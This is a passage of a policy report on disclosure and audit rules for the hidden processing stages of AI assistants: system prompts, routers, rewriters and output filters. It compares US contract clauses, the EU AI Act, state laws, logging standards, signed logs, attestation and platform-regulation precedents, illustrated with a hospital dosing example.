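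Three details limit what the department would learn. First, the contractor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts, so a summary might be enough. The three lines that set off Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 were mostly about tone. An accurate summary, such as "Grok replies in an engaging way and matches the tone of the conversation", would not have alarmed anyone.

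Second, the duty to give notice covers changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 clearly fits any of these categories. A contractor also cannot give advance notice of an accident, such as the code update that brought back Grok's old instructions.

Third, the clause doesn't define an "interaction". If the word means a question and its answer, the log would hold only two of the five records a hospital needs to trace a fault. The assembled context, the identifiers and the raw answer would be missing.

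The Department of Energy has so far left its management and operating contracts out of the policy, citing the complexity of applying it to research. Companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories under such contracts.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for stricter rules on public purchases of AI. She objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so vendors can hand in generic answers that agencies can't compare. Vendors also evaluate their own models and receive users' complaints, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts when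 the memo appeared. For example, xAI signed an 18-month contract for Grok in September 2025.

The Energy clause requires the contractor to summarise users' complaints for the government on request and to run bias tests on sets of questions that the government has approved. The contractor still writes its own documentation, and the clause doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

Hickok also argues that the memo overlooks third-party components. She is right about components inside the model, such as purchased datasets and the tools used to prepare them. But the memo covers changes that a reseller makes afterwards, though only as an optional request.

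Contractors depend on developers for much of this information. Fox Rothschild, a US law firm, advises contractors to write the government's documentation and transparency requirements into their contracts with developers. A large contractor may be able to do this, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### What the EU requires now and later

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed those duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates.

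| Provision | Main content | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53, Annexes XI and XII | Documentation of general-purpose models | Authorities, and companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Article 50 | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI, and marks on generated content | Users and the public | August 2, 2026; for marks on systems already on the market, December 2, 2026 |
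| Articles 12 to 14, for the uses listed in Annex III | Logs, instructions and human oversight | Deployers and their staff | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 12 to 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | The same | August 2, 2028 |

Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules came out only that month. It covers quality management at AI providers, and the other standards are still in development.

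Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the Act treats systems for public authorities separately. This test is harder to apply to a pipeline than to a machine. For example, a provider could sell an assistant in November 2027 and then change its system prompt every week, and it is unclear when those edits would amount to a significant change in design.

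The hospital's assistant may never count as high-risk. The high-risk rules could apply from August 2028 if the provider sells it as a medical device that calculates doses, but they probably won't apply if the provider sells it as a general assistant, even though the pharmacist relies just as much on its answers about doses.

In the meantime, the pharmacist can rely on Article 50. As Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains, it requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers don't have to disclose the stages of input processing to meet this requirement. The article also requires them to mark generated text in a way that machines can detect. Some watermarking schemes are a form of steering, so a provider could comply by adding a stage. Article 50 would not require the provider to explain how the mark works.

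### How far the high-risk rules reach into a pipeline

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, does not mention routers, prompt rewriters or steering in Articles 11 to 14. These articles describe what the information must achieve and let the provider decide which components it covers.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. That description could easily cover a request that went to a weaker model, but it could also cover almost any other event, and a provider might log only errors and crashes.

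The article is specific about one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks out faces in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. A comparable list for the hospital's assistant would include the time, the version of the document store, the question and the person who checked the dose. The Act has no such list for assistants. (The technical formats for such logs are a separate matter.)

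Article 13 gives the deployer more information, since the instructions for use must cover the system's expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. If a provider knows that its router's Cost mode leads to more wrong doses than its Quality mode, it would have to tell the hospital. The same would apply to a rewriter that often drops numbers or a filter known to delete doses. But the duty depends on what the provider knows, so a provider that has never tested its rewriter separately may have nothing to report.

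Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also remain aware of people's tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A pharmacist can't detect that a weaker model has answered unless the screen shows it, so the article can reasonably be read to require a notice. A provider could reply that the pharmacist can judge the dose without one. No court has had to decide the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

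In the EU AI Act, Annex IV comes closest to describing a pipeline. It lists the contents of the technical documentation under Article 11, and it requires providers to describe the system's architecture and how its software components feed into one another. Routers, rewriters and filters are software components, so a complete description would include them. But this documentation is for authorities and the bodies that certify systems, and a hospital using the system gets the instructions for use instead.

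None of these articles does much to help a user contest what a processing stage did. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for when an output filter removes part of an answer.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already applies, and it covers the models behind most assistants. It treats the model as separate from the systems that companies build with it. Annex XI lists what providers must document for the authorities, including the model's architecture, size, training methods, data and energy use. Annex XII has a shorter list for companies that build on the model, which includes how the model can interact with outside software and how much text it can take in. Neither annex has a general entry for classifiers, routers or system prompts,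 because these usually belong to the system around the model.

Ordinary assistants are therefore mostly outside the rules for high-risk uses, and the rules for general-purpose models don't cover most of the stages in which these assistants process input.

The most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, are a partial exception. For these, Annex XI also requires providers to describe, "where applicable", how the software components fit together. A provider that serves its model through a router might have to describe the router, although it could argue that the router is not part of the model.

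The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its documentation form specifies whether each item is for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body), national authorities or companies building on the model. The form follows the annexes, so it covers the model and has no section on run-time stages. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and describes their safety measures. The code lists input and output filters among such measures.

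That is the clearest current European duty to disclose a system prompt. But the code is voluntary and, unlike a harmonised standard, gives signatories no legal presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research points out. And the report goes to the AI Office, so a hospital trying to understand a puzzling AI answer would not see it.

### State laws on the largest models

US state laws on the most advanced models cover little of the deployed system. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of these models must publish a report with each new model. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of them. All these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

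These documents could include a filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons, because it is a precaution against catastrophe. They would not include a filter that deletes paracetamol doses or a router used to save money. A California regulator could therefore learn a good deal about how a developer plans for catastrophes without learning anything about the stages that affect ordinary answers.

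### What companies disclose without a duty

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies each year on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
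| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average was 58 a year earlier, but some of the fall may come from a harder test. The researchers replaced many questions and raised the standard for others, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian report on the index, advises care with the comparison. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

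Only about eight of the 100 indicators concern what happens at run time or how it changes. One covers the system prompt, and another covers "intermediate tokens", which include a model's written reasoning. Three cover the safeguards in the company's own products, those for outside developers and those for business customers. The others cover the quantization of the model customers get, the change log and the versioning protocol. No indicator specifically covers routers, prompt rewriters, memory, retrieval or steering.

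A company could therefore fail all eight indicators and still score 92, so the total is a poor guide to how visible a pipeline is. xAI ties for last with 14 points, although it is one of the few companies that publish their assistants' system prompts. IBM scored 95, missing five indicators, so it must have met at least three of the eight.

Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on basic information about their models, which includes size, architecture and components. If a company doesn't disclose what its model consists of, outsiders will have trouble telling where the model ends and the other stages begin.

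### Trade secrets

Companies object that competitors would copy their system prompts if they published them, and the same objection applies to other stages. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A router's method for choosing a model can qualify, as can a carefully tuned system prompt.

The objection that disclosure helps competitors is strongest against publishing a stage's rule and weaker against the other levels of visibility. Competitors learn little from the fact that an assistant has an output filter, and even less from a notice that the filter removed a line from one pharmacist's answer. A company could object that many such notices together reveal the filter's limits, as Anthropic did when it defended the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, but that objection is about people evading the filter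 rather than rivals copying it.

Disclosure laws mostly require different amounts of detail for different readers. The EU AI Act requires longer documentation for authorities than for companies that build on a model, and officials must keep the longer version confidential. Providers of high-risk systems for law enforcement and migration register them in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

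Only California's method lets readers see that something is missing. Under the European method, an authority receives much of the documentation only on request. An authority that has never heard of a prompt rewriter is unlikely to ask for its record, and nothing in the shorter version would prompt it to ask.

Confidential access also works better for regulators than for deployers. The hospital has to explain a wrong dose to a child's parents, but as a deployer it is entitled to little information about filters or hidden instructions. A confidentiality agreement would address the objection about trade secrets, but a single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get one. This is why the federal government's contract terms matter more than their narrow political purpose suggests.

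The index offers some evidence that openness is commercially viable. Its top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask questions before they sign. But none of the three competes at the frontier, so they may have less to lose from disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### Where the gaps are

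The table compares the rules and the index stage by stage. "Implied" means general wording could cover the stage without naming it. "Largest models" are those the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Article 50 has no column because it concerns the assistant as a whole, and the state laws have none because they cover a stage only if it guards against catastrophe.

| Stage | US memo, optional requests | Energy Department clause | AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027–28) | AI Act and code, general-purpose models (now) | Transparency index |
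|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Named, if a reseller added it | Notice of changes to content moderation | Implied | Named in the code as a safety filter, largest models | Implied, as a safeguard |
| Router | Implied, if a reseller added it | Implied, if the contractor added it to another company's model | Implied | Implied, largest models | No |
| Prompt rewriter | Implied, if a reseller added it | Implied, if the contractor added it to another company's model | Implied | Implied, largest models | No |
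| System prompt | Named | Description on request | Implied | Named in the code, largest models | Named |
| Memory and retrieval | Source citations only | No | Implied | Implied, largest models | No |
| Steering and sampling | Implied, if a reseller added it | Implied, if the contractor added it to another company's model | Implied | Implied, largest models | No |
| Output filter | Named, by type of output | Notice of changes to content moderation | Implied | Named in the code as a safety filter, largest models | Implied, as a safeguard |

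## How a record of the stages is written and verified

Neither the Energy Department's clause nor the EU AI Act lists the events that an assistant should log. A usable specification defines which events each stage records, which fields each record contains, how long records are kept, who may read them, and how a reader would notice that one is missing.

Suppose the output filter deletes the dose from the answer about the 20 kg child. If the specification counts only refusals as events, the deletion is not recorded, because the pharmacist did get an answer. If the specification has a field for the filter's decision but none for the text, technicians can see that the filter acted but not what it removed. And if the hospital keeps its records for only 30 days, the record will be gone by the time the child's parents complain two months later.

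### Existing formats

The simplest records are the fields that AI services return to a developer's software with each answer. Some identify the model that answered, give a code when a filter acts, or report a fallback, as Anthropic's service does for Claude Fable 5. Providers use different names for these fields, so a hospital with two providers has to match the names before it can compare their records.

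OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for recording AI operations. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a search. The fields include the model requested and the model that answered, which can reveal a router's choice. Other fields hold the sampling settings, the system prompt, the messages, the search query and the documents found.

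These conventions describe a call from the client's side. The hospital's software can record the instructions it sent, but not the ones the provider adds afterwards, so the system prompt field may look complete when it isn't. The conventions have no dedicated operation for an input classifier, a prompt rewriter, steering or an output filter. If the rewriter is itself a language model, it leaves an ordinary "chat" span, and a reader has to guess that this step reworded the question. The conventions recommend recording an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but not a date or version. If the old and new formulary pages share an identifier, the record looks the same whichever one the model received.

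The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

A Microsoft extension fills part of the gap by letting developers record each filter's decision and reason and, optionally, the text before and after filtering. According to Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, an entry can also name the policy behind a finding, which a pharmacist would need to contest a deletion. The extension works well for filters the hospital runs itself, but it can't recover text from a filter on the provider's servers that returns only a code.

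*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for recording refusals. It is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which has not endorsed it. The draft responds to an incident in January 2026 in which, according to Kamimura, Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check that claim. Under the draft, the software logs an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It then logs exactly one outcome: DENY, GENERATE or ERROR.

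The draft has no outcome for a weakened answer, so if the filter deletes the dose, the log contains GENERATE, as it would for an intact answer. The ATTEMPT has an optional field for the model's name, but the software writes the ATTEMPT before the safety checks, so the field wouldn't reveal a later fallback to another model. The draft allows providers to add fields that cover both cases but doesn't require them to.

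| Stage | Fields in some providers' responses | OpenTelemetry | Added by Microsoft's extension | Kamimura's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Error code or refusal category | No dedicated field | Decision, reason and policy | Refusals |
| Router | Answering model | Requested and answering model | Nothing | Optional model name, before the checks |
| Prompt rewriter | Revised prompt, for some images | Search query, if switched on | Nothing | Nothing |
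| System prompt | Nothing | Client's own instructions, if switched on | Nothing | Nothing |
| Memory and retrieval | Citations, in some products | Documents and scores, if switched on | Nothing | Nothing |
| Steering and sampling | Nothing | Sampling settings only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Output filter | Code for a filtered answer | No dedicated field | Decision, reason and policy, with text if switched on | Refusals, optional hash of the output |

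PROV, a much older and more general standard, can describe every stage. The web standards body W3C adopted its data model, which Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, edited. PROV has entities (such as a text), activities that act on them, and agents that bear responsibility. As Dublin Core summarises it, relations such as "used" and "was derived from" connect the three. For the prompt rewriter, a record could consist of four statements:

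- The rewriting used the question as typed.
- The reworded question was generated by the rewriting.
- The reworded question was derived from the question as typed.
- The reworded question was attributed to the hospital.

With both texts attached, technicians could trace the loss of "20 kg" to the rewriter. They could also describe steering as a setting that the model's computation used. But PROV doesn't list the stages that an assistant has to report, so a record that omits steering is still valid. An AI specification would have to add that list.

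### One request, three versions

The table shows what a record could look like for the pharmacist's question on October 6, 2026, if the output filter had deleted the dose. All the values are invented.

| Stage | For the pharmacist | For the hospital | For an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | No notice | Allowed under policy 12 | Policy 12, blocks 0.2% of questions |
| Router | No notice | Quality mode, model A, version 3 | Model A, version 3, as approved |
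| Prompt rewriter | "Searched for: maximum paracetamol dose, child, 20 kg" | Question before and after | Rewriter version 7, hashes of both texts |
| System prompt | No notice | Full text of the hospital's layer, hash of the provider's | Hashes of both layers, last change October 2 |
| Memory and retrieval | "Source: paracetamol monograph, reviewed May 2026" | No notes used; queries, 12 passages used, 68 results rejected | Version and hash of each document |
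| Model, with steering and sampling | No notice | "300 mg, up to 1,200 mg a day"; temperature 0.2; no steering declared | Signed hashes of weights, steering policy and sampler |
| Output filter | "The filter removed part of this answer. Check the monograph." | One line removed under self-harm policy 4, text before and after | Policy 4, cuts 4% of answers on children's wards and 0.1% on adult wards |

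The pharmacist gets three short lines, and only the last requires action. The hospital's version contains the most text. The auditor sees little of the conversation, but if this case needs a closer look, the auditor can use the hashes to check that the texts the hospital hands over are the originals.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Another individual draft at the IETF points out that operators can alter the audit logs they control. After a wrong dose, the operator that keeps the log may itself be at fault.

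A hash lets a reader detect changes to a text. If the hospital gives an auditor the hash of the raw answer on Monday and the answer itself on Friday, the auditor can hash the answer and compare the two hashes. If someone changed "300 mg" to "30 mg" in between, the hashes won't match. A match proves that the text is the same as on Monday, but not who wrote it or whether the model produced it.

A digital signature identifies the record's author. The provider signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record, but the holder can also sign a false record.

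A signed record can still disappear. In an append-only log, the operator adds entries but can't remove or edit old ones without leaving evidence. The simplest version makes each hash depend on the one before:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where eₙ is the nth entry and H the hash function. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept the hash of entry 1,000 will notice. Without such an outside copy, the operator could quietly recompute the whole chain.

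In larger logs, the hashes form a tree, where each hash combines two from the level below. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular record, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

Kamimura's draft builds on SCITT, an architecture for such logs that the IETF published in June 2026. The AI system signs each entry and sends it to a separate transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt proving that the log included it. A dishonest service might still show the hospital one version of the log and the regulator another. Kamimura suggests that readers compare the signed root hashes of their trees, or that providers register entries with several services. Neither the log nor the receipts protect against a provider and a service that collude.

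### Attestation and deployment manifests

Signed logs preserve what the provider reported. Remote attestation gives evidence about the software that was running:

1. A processor with an isolated area computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. The reader sends the processor a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key protected by its hardware.
4. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

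The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one. A successful check proves that the expected software loaded, if the processor's manufacturer is trustworthy and the isolation holds. The check does not cover stages that run elsewhere, such as the hospital's own rewriter.

Camargo extends this to the parts of an AI service that can change independently. His signed record is

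R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t),

where θ stands for the model's weights, I for the steering policy, S for the sampler, C for the serving code and t for the time. K is the signing key. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant on March 1 and keeps its R. After a complaint on April 10, the auditor obtains a new one, in which only H(I) and the time differ. The steering policy has changed since the test, so the March results may no longer apply. Camargo also wants providers to log every policy change with a signature, which would give the date.

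This record leaves out the system prompt and retrieval. Camargo's deployment manifest includes both, but its formula has no serving code, time or signature. A hospital would want a record that combines the two and adds entries for the router, the rewriter and memory, which neither formula lists separately. It would also want a hash for each document, because a single hash for the whole document store changes whenever anyone edits a page. At a busy hospital, that might happen every day even if nothing is wrong.

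An unchanged hash doesn't mean that everyone gets the same treatment, either, because a single steering policy can depend on who is asking.

None of these methods shows that a policy is acceptable. A filter that deletes every paracetamol dose would pass every check if the provider had declared it honestly. Camargo likewise says that verification doesn't establish political neutrality, commercial fairness or legality, and leaves those judgements to independent reviewers. The reviewers would need to read the policy, because a hash doesn't reveal its contents.

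### Attestation in use

The best-known deployed example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, which handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple puts the hashes of its server software in a public append-only log, and the device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in that log. Outsiders can inspect the published software and run it in a test environment on a Mac. Apple has released source code for some security-critical components, but researchers have to study much of the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

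Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, also use attestation to protect requests in the cloud. The companies designed these services to keep user data private, even from themselves, which can make it harder to explain how an answer was produced. Apple's servers, for example, don't retain a request after answering it, so a user who got a wrong answer might find out which software was approved to run but would find no server record of what each stage did to the question.

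### Repeating the computation

An auditor who has the model's weights and the assembled context can also check a provider's work by rerunning the model on that context. Sampling makes the answers vary, but the auditor can mostly reproduce them by using the provider's seed, the starting number for the random choices. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, but describes reusing a seed as making the same result only "more likely".

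Rounding causes further differences. Computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. The order of additions may depend on the hardware or on how many requests it processes together. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a difference that small can change which one the model writes.

Token-DiFR, a method that Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed in late 2025, allows for such differences. The auditor's copy of the model follows the provider's answer token by token, using the same seed. At each step, the test measures how far the provider's token departs from the copy's choice. Since the copy always continues from the provider's text, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Suppose that rounding changes 1% of tokens and a secretly quantized model changes 10%. In an answer of 300 tokens, the auditor would expect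 about 3 mismatches from an honest provider and 30 from a dishonest one. (These rates are invented.)

Undeclared steering could also cause mismatches if it is strong enough to change the model's choices. But the comparison covers only the raw answer, so a provider could pass it and still filter out the dose afterwards. For closed models, the provider would also have to give an auditor access to the weights or to a trusted copy.

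### Private conversations in the log

To repeat a computation, the auditor needs the text, which at a hospital may include a child's name, weight and diagnosis. Partly for privacy, OpenTelemetry advises developers of logging tools not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. A hospital that kept this default could look up which model answered the pharmacist and how many tokens it used, but not the question or the answer. For the auditor to have the text, the hospital has to turn on text recording before the fault occurs.

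For systems in everyday use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive or bulky text separately and keeping only a reference to it in the log. The hospital can then let many technicians monitor the assistant's speed while allowing only a few to read patients' questions. An April 2026 copy of the conventions still listed a common format for these references as work to be done.

Kamimura's draft forbids storing the prompt in the log and requires a hash instead. That keeps harmful and private text out, but nobody can see from a hash that the rewriter dropped "20 kg". A hash also protects short, predictable questions poorly. 200 drugs, 100 body weights and 50 ways to phrase the question make a million possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds and look for a match. The draft suggests access controls, limits on the number of queries and limited retention, but these help little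 once someone has copied the log. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would make guessing impractical for anyone who doesn't have that value.

An append-only log also makes it hard to delete a patient's data. Kamimura recommends support for crypto-shredding, in which the operator encrypts the data and later destroys the key. If each patient's text has its own key, the hospital can make one patient's text unreadable without changing the log's hashes.

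Running the model on the hospital's own computers doesn't solve the privacy problem. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put unique markers into prompts and searched for them after the model had answered. They recovered prompts from the computer's memory and found that some applications also saved them to disk without encryption. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, a flaw let one logged-in client restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials. A hospital's deletion policy therefore has to cover both the official log and the copies that the serving software makes.

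Retention periods balance privacy against the time complaints take. Kamimura suggests at least six months for voluntary transparency, two years for systems with legal duties to keep records, and five years where accountability matters most. A hospital could delete the text before the hashes and version numbers. It could then still identify the model and formulary behind an old answer, but couldn't rerun the query.

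### Storage

Text takes up little space. Microsoft's sample input of 3,254 tokens is about 13 kilobytes at four characters per token. If 500 staff each ask 40 questions a day, assembled contexts of that size add up to 260 megabytes a day, or 95 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap drive.

The rejected search results would take more storage. Eighty results of 2,000 characters each would add 160 kilobytes per question and more than a terabyte a year. The hospital can avoid most of this by storing each version of a document once and logging only identifiers and scores. Agents that work for hours produce far longer transcripts, so their deployers may have to limit full-text storage to a sample of tasks and every task that leads to a complaint.

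### Finding what the log leaves out

A log that omits a stage can look as complete as one that includes it. Kamimura's draft has a check for missing outcomes:

number of ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs.

If a log has 10,000 attempts, 9,700 generated answers, 250 refusals and 49 errors, one outcome is missing or still pending. The reader also has to match each outcome to its attempt, because a duplicate outcome can hide a missing one. If someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome, the totals still balance, but the transparency service's log would reveal the deletion. A request that the system never logged leaves no trace. Kamimura acknowledges this and adds that attestation doesn't by itself prove that the system logged every request.

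The draft is also new. It lists no known implementations by outsiders, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted an evidence package based on it.

The same check could work for stages. The specification would list all seven and require an entry from each for every request, even if the entry is only "no change" or "not reached". A missing entry would then be as obvious as a missing outcome. But the check can't reveal a stage that the provider left off the list.

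Linked hashes can help detect unrecorded changes to text between stages. Each stage that handles text would record a hash of its input and a hash of its output. If the hash of the model's raw answer differs from the output filter's input hash, something changed the text in between. A provider could still disguise a hidden filter by recording it as part of the declared one. Steering wouldn't cause a mismatch either, because it acts before the raw answer exists. An auditor would need attestation or a repeat of the computation to detect it.

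To find requests the provider never logged, the hospital can use METR's method of checking a random sample against the records. It has to draw the sample from its own copies of delivered answers, which the provider can't edit.

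## Disclosure rules for search engines and online platforms

Search engines and social networks chose, ranked and removed material long before AI assistants existed, and regulators have spent more than two decades deciding what these companies should disclose. Ranking resembles an assistant's retrieval stage, and removing posts resembles the work of its classifiers and output filters. The disclosure rules have had mixed results, and some of the better ones depend on features that a generated answer lacks.

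### Labels on paid results

In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that several search engines mixed paid listings with ordinary results. The FTC's staff replied in June 2002 with a letter to the industry. It distinguished paid placement, where a website pays for a higher position, from paid inclusion, where a website pays to be in the index or to be updated more often, without any promise about its position. The staff asked search engines to mark each paid placement clearly, explain their use of paid inclusion, and avoid misleading people about how they chose results.

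A label on a paid placement shows the user that payment affected that result. The explanation of paid inclusion is weaker because it discloses only that the practice exists, so a user comparing ten results could not tell which were included because their owners had paid.

In 2013, FTC staff wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones that the marking of ads had become less noticeable, especially for ads directly above the ordinary results. They cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise these ads as different from the results below. The staff recommended shading, a visible border or both, with an unambiguous label close to the ad. For search results that a device reads aloud, they wanted a spoken disclosure that ordinary listeners could hear and understand, so the FTC had considered assistants that speak their answers well before ChatGPT.

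Both letters were non-binding staff guidance, although the law against deceptive practices that they interpret is binding. Labels on search ads became universal, but the companies still chose the design. Later in 2013, Google replaced the shaded background behind its ads with a small yellow "Ad" label.

The companies have a reason to prefer weak labels. In an experiment that Edelman and Gilchrist published in 2012, users who saw the words "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored link" or "Ad", though all three labels were equally true. A rule that requires a label without specifying its wording and appearance leaves those choices to companies that lose money when users notice the label.

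### The main parameters of a ranking

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects companies that depend on search engines and online marketplaces to reach customers. Under Article 5, a search engine must publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine its ranking and their relative importance. A marketplace must include the same kind of information in its terms for sellers. If sellers can pay to influence their position, the description must explain how.

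The article expressly does not require companies to disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people manipulate results in ways that harm consumers. If a search engine demotes or removes a particular website after a third party complains, the article also gives the website's owner the right to inspect the complaint.

In December 2020, the European Commission added non-binding guidelines under which companies should explain why the main ranking parameters matter, not just list them. Payment for ranking can also be indirect. A hotel that accepts extra obligations towards a booking site, such as buying a premium service, may be paying for its rank even if it is not invoiced for ranking.

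If the hotel falls from third place to thirtieth, the description may list price, reviews and commission as factors, but it won't show which of them caused the fall. The hotel can adjust its prices and see what happens, so the rule is more useful for planning than for explaining a drop in rank. In its first review, in 2023, the Commission found that many platforms did not comply fully and that many businesses did not know their rights. In November 2025 it proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws had overtaken it.

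### Five articles of the Digital Services Act

The most important of those newer laws is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. It places general duties on all online intermediaries, further duties on hosting services and online platforms, and the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hosting services store material that users supply, and online platforms also distribute it to the public.

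| Rule | Stage it exposes | Level of visibility | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC letters, paid placement | Paid ranking | That it acted on this result | Everyone who searches |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Ranking | The rule, in outline | The public for search engines, sellers for marketplaces |
| DSA, Article 14 | Content moderation | That it exists and the rule it follows | Users |
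| DSA, Article 15 | Content moderation | Totals, with indicators of accuracy and error for automated tools | The public |
| DSA, Article 17 | Removal, demotion and suspension | That it acted, what it did and under which rule | The user whose content or account it affects |
| DSA, Article 27 | Recommender system | The rule, in outline | Users |
| DSA, Article 40 | Potentially any stage of a very large service | Up to all four levels, depending on the request | Regulators and approved researchers |

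Article 14 requires the terms of service to describe the tools a company uses to moderate content, including automated ones. Article 15 requires a report on moderation at least once a year. A similar report for an AI assistant would be valuable to a hospital, which could use the output filter's error rate to judge whether the deletion of one dose was a rare error.

Article 27 extends the disclosure of main parameters from sellers to ordinary users. A platform must set out the most significant criteria it uses to recommend posts or products, and any options for changing them.

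Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a very large service's algorithms work. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Others with a suitable project can use data that is already public on the service. The law ties vetted researchers' access to their research question rather than to stages specified in advance. This avoids the weakness of a fixed list but requires researchers to know enough to ask a good question.

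### The statement of reasons

Article 17 comes closest to what the pharmacist needs. When a hosting service restricts something a user posted because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must send that user a statement of reasons. The duty covers removal, demotion in a ranking, loss of payments, and account suspension. Including demotion was significant because a user whose post is demoted sees nothing missing.

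The table lists the required fields, and the last column shows how each applies to the case in which an output filter deleted the line with the child's paracetamol dose.

| Field | What the platform must tell the user | For the deleted dose |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | What it did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long | One line removed from this answer |
| Facts | The circumstances it relied on, and whether it acted on a complaint or on its own initiative | The line stated a maximum dose; the provider's own check flagged it |
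| Automation | Whether software found the content and whether software helped make the decision | Software did both |
| Legal ground | The law that the content allegedly breaks, and why | None |
| Contractual ground | The term that the content allegedly breaks, and why | Self-harm policy 4, which covers amounts of medicine |
| Redress | How to complain, use an out-of-court settlement body or go to court | A link for reporting the error to whoever runs the filter |

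From the first field alone, the pharmacist would know to check the monograph. The hospital could use the contractual ground and redress fields to argue that a policy on self-harm should not apply to staff on a children's ward. None of the fields discloses how the classifier works internally.

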